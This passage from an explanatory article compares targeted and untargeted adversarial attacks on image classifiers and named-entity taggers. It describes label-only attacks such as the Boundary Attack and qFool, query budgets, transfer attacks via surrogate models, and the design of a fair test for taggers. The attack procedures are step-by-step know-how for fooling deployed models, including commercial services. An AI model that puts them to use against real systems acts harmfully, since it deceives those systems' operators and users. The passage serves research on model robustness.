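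A tagger that excludes ill-formed sequences divides the space among fewer outputs. With four entity types in IOB2, only 38.6 million of the 3.5 billion sequences of ten tags are well-formed. If these occupied equal volumes, the extra radius would be 2.36 instead of 2.64. Ill-formed sequences would occupy no volume, so no attack could produce one.

Equal shares are the least realistic assumption, because most words in ordinary text aren't part of a name. Suppose instead that O fills 80% of the space for each token and each of the eight entity tags fills 2.5% (invented figures). To suppress a two-word name, the attacker must reach a region that fills 0.8² = 64% of the space, which is more than half, so the argument adds no extra radius. To change the name to a particular other type, the region fills 0.025² = 0.06%, which adds 1.53. Forcing O on all ten tokens of a sentence would add 0.84, the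 same as forcing one chosen tag out of nine equally large ones.

These volumes suggest another reason why suppression is often easier than replacement, besides how close a particular word's scores are. If O has by far the largest region, most points are close to it. But the volumes give only an upper limit on the distance for typical points, and a particular city name may still be closer to the organisation region. Word vectors also don't fill a cube evenly, and nobody has measured how much of their space each tag takes up.

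## Attackers who see only the model's outputs

A targeted attack can require few edits but many queries. In the earlier example, the attacker may replace up to two words of a ten-word sentence and has ten synonyms for each, which allows 4,600 edited texts. Suppose, with invented figures, that 46 of these texts make the tagger mislabel a place name, and that 4 of those 46 make it assign the tag B-ORG. Replacing two words is then enough for either goal, but an attacker who tries the texts in random order needs an average of 98 queries to find any wrong tag and 920 to find B-ORG. With a limit of 512 queries, as in SeqAttack's tests, the untargeted attack would succeed more than 99% of the time and the targeted attack 38% of the time.

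An attacker who sees only the final tags can't measure progress until a tag changes, whereas one who can read gradients or scores can use them to guide the search before then. This limitation matters more for a targeted attack. An untargeted attacker can stop as soon as any tag changes, but a targeted attacker may query the model thousands of times without learning how close the input is to one that the model would tag B-ORG.

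### Walking back from the target class

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, solved this problem for images by starting at the other end. Their Boundary Attack needs only the label that a classifier outputs. It begins with an image that already has a wanted label and moves towards the original:

1. For an untargeted attack, draw random pixels until the classifier gives them a label other than the original one. For a targeted attack, take any picture that the classifier assigns to the target class.
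2. Take a random step that keeps the distance to the original the same, and query the classifier. If the label is no longer a wanted one, undo the step.
3. Otherwise, move slightly towards the original and query again. Undo this move too if the wanted label disappears.
4. Repeat until even tiny moves towards the original fail.

The attack adjusts the size of its random steps. If the boundary is nearly flat at the scale of a step, about half of the steps should keep the label the attacker wants, so the attack takes smaller steps when fewer than half do.

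In one example, Brendel and colleagues started from a picture of a Dalmatian and moved towards a picture of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, a person would see only the cat, but the network still output "Dalmatian". The network had labelled the starting picture correctly, so "Dalmatian" became a mistake only as the picture came to look like the cat.

The table gives the median squared error per pixel value, in millionths, for the Boundary Attack and for the best white-box attack that Brendel and colleagues ran for each goal. The length ratio is the square root of the targeted error divided by the untargeted error.

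| Images | Boundary, untargeted | Boundary, targeted | Length ratio | White-box, untargeted | White-box, targeted | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3,600 | 6,500 | 1.3 | 2,200 | 4,800 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.6 | 33 | 2.4 | 5.8 | 30 | 2.3 |
| ImageNet (VGG-19 network) | 0.29 | 9.9 | 5.8 | 0.19 | 5.7 | 5.5 |

The two length ratios are almost the same on every dataset. So if the attacker can make enough queries, seeing only labels hardly increases the relative distance to a chosen class. The ratio on ImageNet is higher than the threefold difference Carlini and Wagner measured, partly because other attacks found shorter untargeted changes than theirs. If their attack were used for both goals, the ratio on VGG-19 would be 3.2.

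Attackers who see only labels need many more queries than attackers who can also use gradients. On another ImageNet network, ResNet-50, the untargeted Boundary Attack used an average of 1.2 million queries per image. Carlini and Wagner's attack used 16,000 predictions and as many gradients, and DeepFool used 7 predictions and 37 gradients. Brendel and colleagues don't give an average for the targeted version of the Boundary Attack.

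They also attacked two commercial models from Clarifai, one for brands and one for celebrities. In these attacks, they counted any other name, or no name at all, as a success. In tagging terms, this combines replacement with suppression and doesn't test either goal separately.

### Estimating which way the boundary faces

Most services won't allow a million queries about one picture. Liu and colleagues stopped the untargeted Boundary Attack on VGG-19 after about 10,000 queries, when its median squared error was 461 millionths. Brendel and colleagues reached 0.29 millionths on their own sample of images. Because these errors are squared, the change to the image was about 40 times as large in Liu and colleagues' test.

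Liu and colleagues' attack, qFool, uses its queries more efficiently. The untargeted version adds random noise to the original image until the label changes, then finds where the line between the original and the noisy image crosses the decision boundary. It tries many small random shifts around this point, adds up those that give a wrong label, and subtracts those that give the right one. The parts of the shifts that run along the boundary mostly cancel, which leaves an estimate of the direction straight across it. Because the boundary is nearly flat there, this should also be the shortest way out from the original, so qFool returns to the original and searches in that direction. No image in their tests needed more than four rounds of this process.

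Neither half of the method works when the attacker wants a chosen class. Random noise almost never produces one particular label out of 1,000, so the attacker has to start from a picture of the target class. The boundary can't be treated as flat over the distance from that picture to the original, so a direction estimated near the starting point may be wrong near the original. The targeted version therefore takes a short step into the target region, draws a new line from there to the original, finds the boundary on that line, and estimates the direction again. It repeats these steps, moving along the boundary in many small stages instead of jumping to the nearest point.

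These are qFool's squared errors on VGG-19, in millionths. The last column is for a version that tries only smooth noise patterns, which leaves fewer directions to explore.

| Goal | Queries | Measured on | All patterns | Smooth patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | about 10,000 | 50 images (median) | 11.6 | 6.2 |
| Targeted | 50,000 | one image | 440 | 112 |

Even with five times as many queries, the targeted change was four to six times as long as the untargeted one. This comparison comes from a single image, a thistle-like plant that the attack made the network classify as a vase, so it is weak evidence for the size of the gap.

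Another of their tests shows more clearly that the search causes part of the difficulty. They attacked a picture of a school bus with "golden retriever" as the target, starting from three pictures of dogs. After about 100,000 queries each, the errors were 309, 707 and 308 millionths. The nearest point that the network classifies as a golden retriever is the same in all three cases, so at least one search ended far from it. Starting closer didn't help either, since the dog picture furthest from the bus picture gave the smallest error. The starting point seems to matter less for untargeted attacks. Brendel and colleagues ran their untargeted attack ten times on one image, and it always ended at one of two changes of similar size.

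Liu and colleagues fooled Google's commercial image service with 500 to 1,500 queries, in one case changing the label from "flag" to "sky". They accepted any wrong label, so we can't tell how many queries an attack aimed at "sky" would take.

### Ten times as many queries

*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 attacks that query the model and 30 that don't. It allowed untargeted attacks 10,000 queries per image and targeted attacks 100,000, because most of the targeted attacks would not have succeeded on even one image with 10,000. Targeted attacks still used more queries and succeeded less often, although both kinds were allowed to change the image by the same amount.

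The tenfold limit also reflects the choice of target. The target for each image was the class in the middle of the network's ranking, roughly the 500th of 1,000 on ImageNet. Targeting the second-ranked class would probably have taken far fewer queries. Because the limits differ, the benchmark's success rates understate the gap between targeted and untargeted attacks under a single query limit.

A targeted attack can work with labels alone if the attacker can make enough queries. Against networks with added defences, the two best label-only attacks produced the chosen class for more than 70% of images. Two older attacks often failed on every image.

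*Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) compares targeted and untargeted attacks more fairly, limiting both to 1,000 queries on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, where the number of classes makes targeting hardest, it tests only untargeted attacks.

### Agreeing on the error but not on the class

An attacker who can't query the model can try a transfer attack, which means making an adversarial example on another model, called a surrogate, and hoping it also works on the real one. Zheng and colleagues found that targeted examples transferred worse than untargeted ones, even though the targeted attacks could change each pixel twice as much (0.06 of the full range instead of 0.03) and usually ran for more steps.

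A likely reason is that the same change can make two networks misclassify a picture but give it different labels. Networks trained on the same pictures probably rely on similar features to recognise a dam, so a change that hides those features lowers the score for "dam" on both. The class that then scores highest depends on small differences among the other scores, and there is no reason to expect those differences to be the same in both networks.

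Zheng and colleagues' pictures of what the networks respond to fit this account. In successful attacks, the network stopped responding to the main object and responded to unimportant parts of the image. One transfer attack instead adds features of another class to the image. On the dam image, it failed when limited to small changes. Larger changes made the network answer "jellyfish", and still larger ones "bubble". Since one network's wrong answer can vary with the size of the change, two networks can easily give different wrong answers.

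In the benchmark, retraining or adjusting the surrogate before the attack greatly narrowed the gap between targeted and untargeted attacks. The gap therefore depends partly on how well the surrogate imitates the real model.

Targeted and untargeted transfer rates can have different denominators, which makes them hard to compare. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) defines the untargeted rate over all examples that fool the surrogate, and the targeted rate only over those that produced the chosen class on it. Suppose 100 images fool the surrogate, 50 of them with the chosen class. If only those 50 fool the second model, and all of them produce the chosen class there too, the targeted rate is 100% and the untargeted rate is 50%. The targeted rate could not be higher if both were measured on the same images. *Boosting the Targeted Transferability of Adversarial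 Examples* (2024) avoids this problem by measuring the targeted rate over all adversarial examples.

A few queries may make up for much of the disagreement. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) combines several surrogates and uses the real model's scores to adjust their weights. It reports over 90% success for targeted attacks with fewer than three queries, and almost 100% for untargeted attacks with fewer than two. On these figures, choosing the class takes about one more query. But *TransferBench*, a benchmark presented at NeurIPS in 2025, finds that researchers had tested such attacks only under overly optimistic conditions, so that estimate may apply only to favourable cases. Researchers hadn't examined how the choice of surrogates affects the result, how the attacks do against robust models, or whether the queries were needed.

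Recent studies of transfer mostly don't measure whether an attack produces the class the attacker chose. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) counts an example as transferring if it causes any misclassification. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) tests 3,540 pairs of detectors and finds that success depends on the combination of surrogate, attack and attacked model, so a low success rate from one surrogate doesn't show that a model is safe. A detector that only decides between real and fake has one wrong answer for each input, so targeted and untargeted attacks on it have the same goal. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) points out that transfer attacks come with no guarantee of success on the attacked model, which matters most to an attacker who needs one particular output and can't check the result.

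### Text under a query limit

Researchers have tested label-only attacks on text under tight query limits, but usually on tasks that are of little use for studying targeting. *TextHacker* (2022) compares attacks on BERT with limits of 2,000 queries or more, using film reviews that are either positive or negative, so there is again only one wrong answer. *LBA* (2026) compares label-only attacks when queries are scarce, and includes two older attacks that use the model's confidence scores. Boucher and colleagues tested both targeted and untargeted attacks on language inference, but used a different number of sentence pairs for each.

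No published experiment appears to compare targeted and untargeted attacks on a sequence labeller under the same query limit. Such an experiment can't simply use the Boundary Attack, because there are too few texts between two sentences. To make a tagger label Liverpool as an organisation in "He lives in Liverpool", an attacker could start from "He plays for Liverpool" and restore the original words one at a time. The only texts in between are "He lives for Liverpool" and "He plays in Liverpool". If the tagger labels Liverpool as an organisation in "He lives for Liverpool", the label may well be correct, because the sentence could describe a devoted fan.

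A fair test would keep the following the same for both goals:

- the tagger, the sentences and the name under attack;
- the permitted edits, with a check that the name's right tag hasn't changed;
- the information the tagger returns, either tags or scores;
- the number of queries, including those spent on finding a starting text;
- the search program, apart from the output it aims for;
- the rule on whether other tags in the sentence may change.

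The tester would then try to cause any error on the name, to make the model miss it, and to make the model label it as each wrong type in turn. Averaging the results over the wrong types would hide the difference between the easiest and hardest types to produce.

Text has an advantage over images in such a test because the tester can sometimes check every allowed edit. If the rules allow only 4,600 edited versions of a sentence, running the model on all of them shows for certain whether any produces a chosen output. The share of achievable outputs that an attack fails to produce within 512 queries then measures only how hard the search is.
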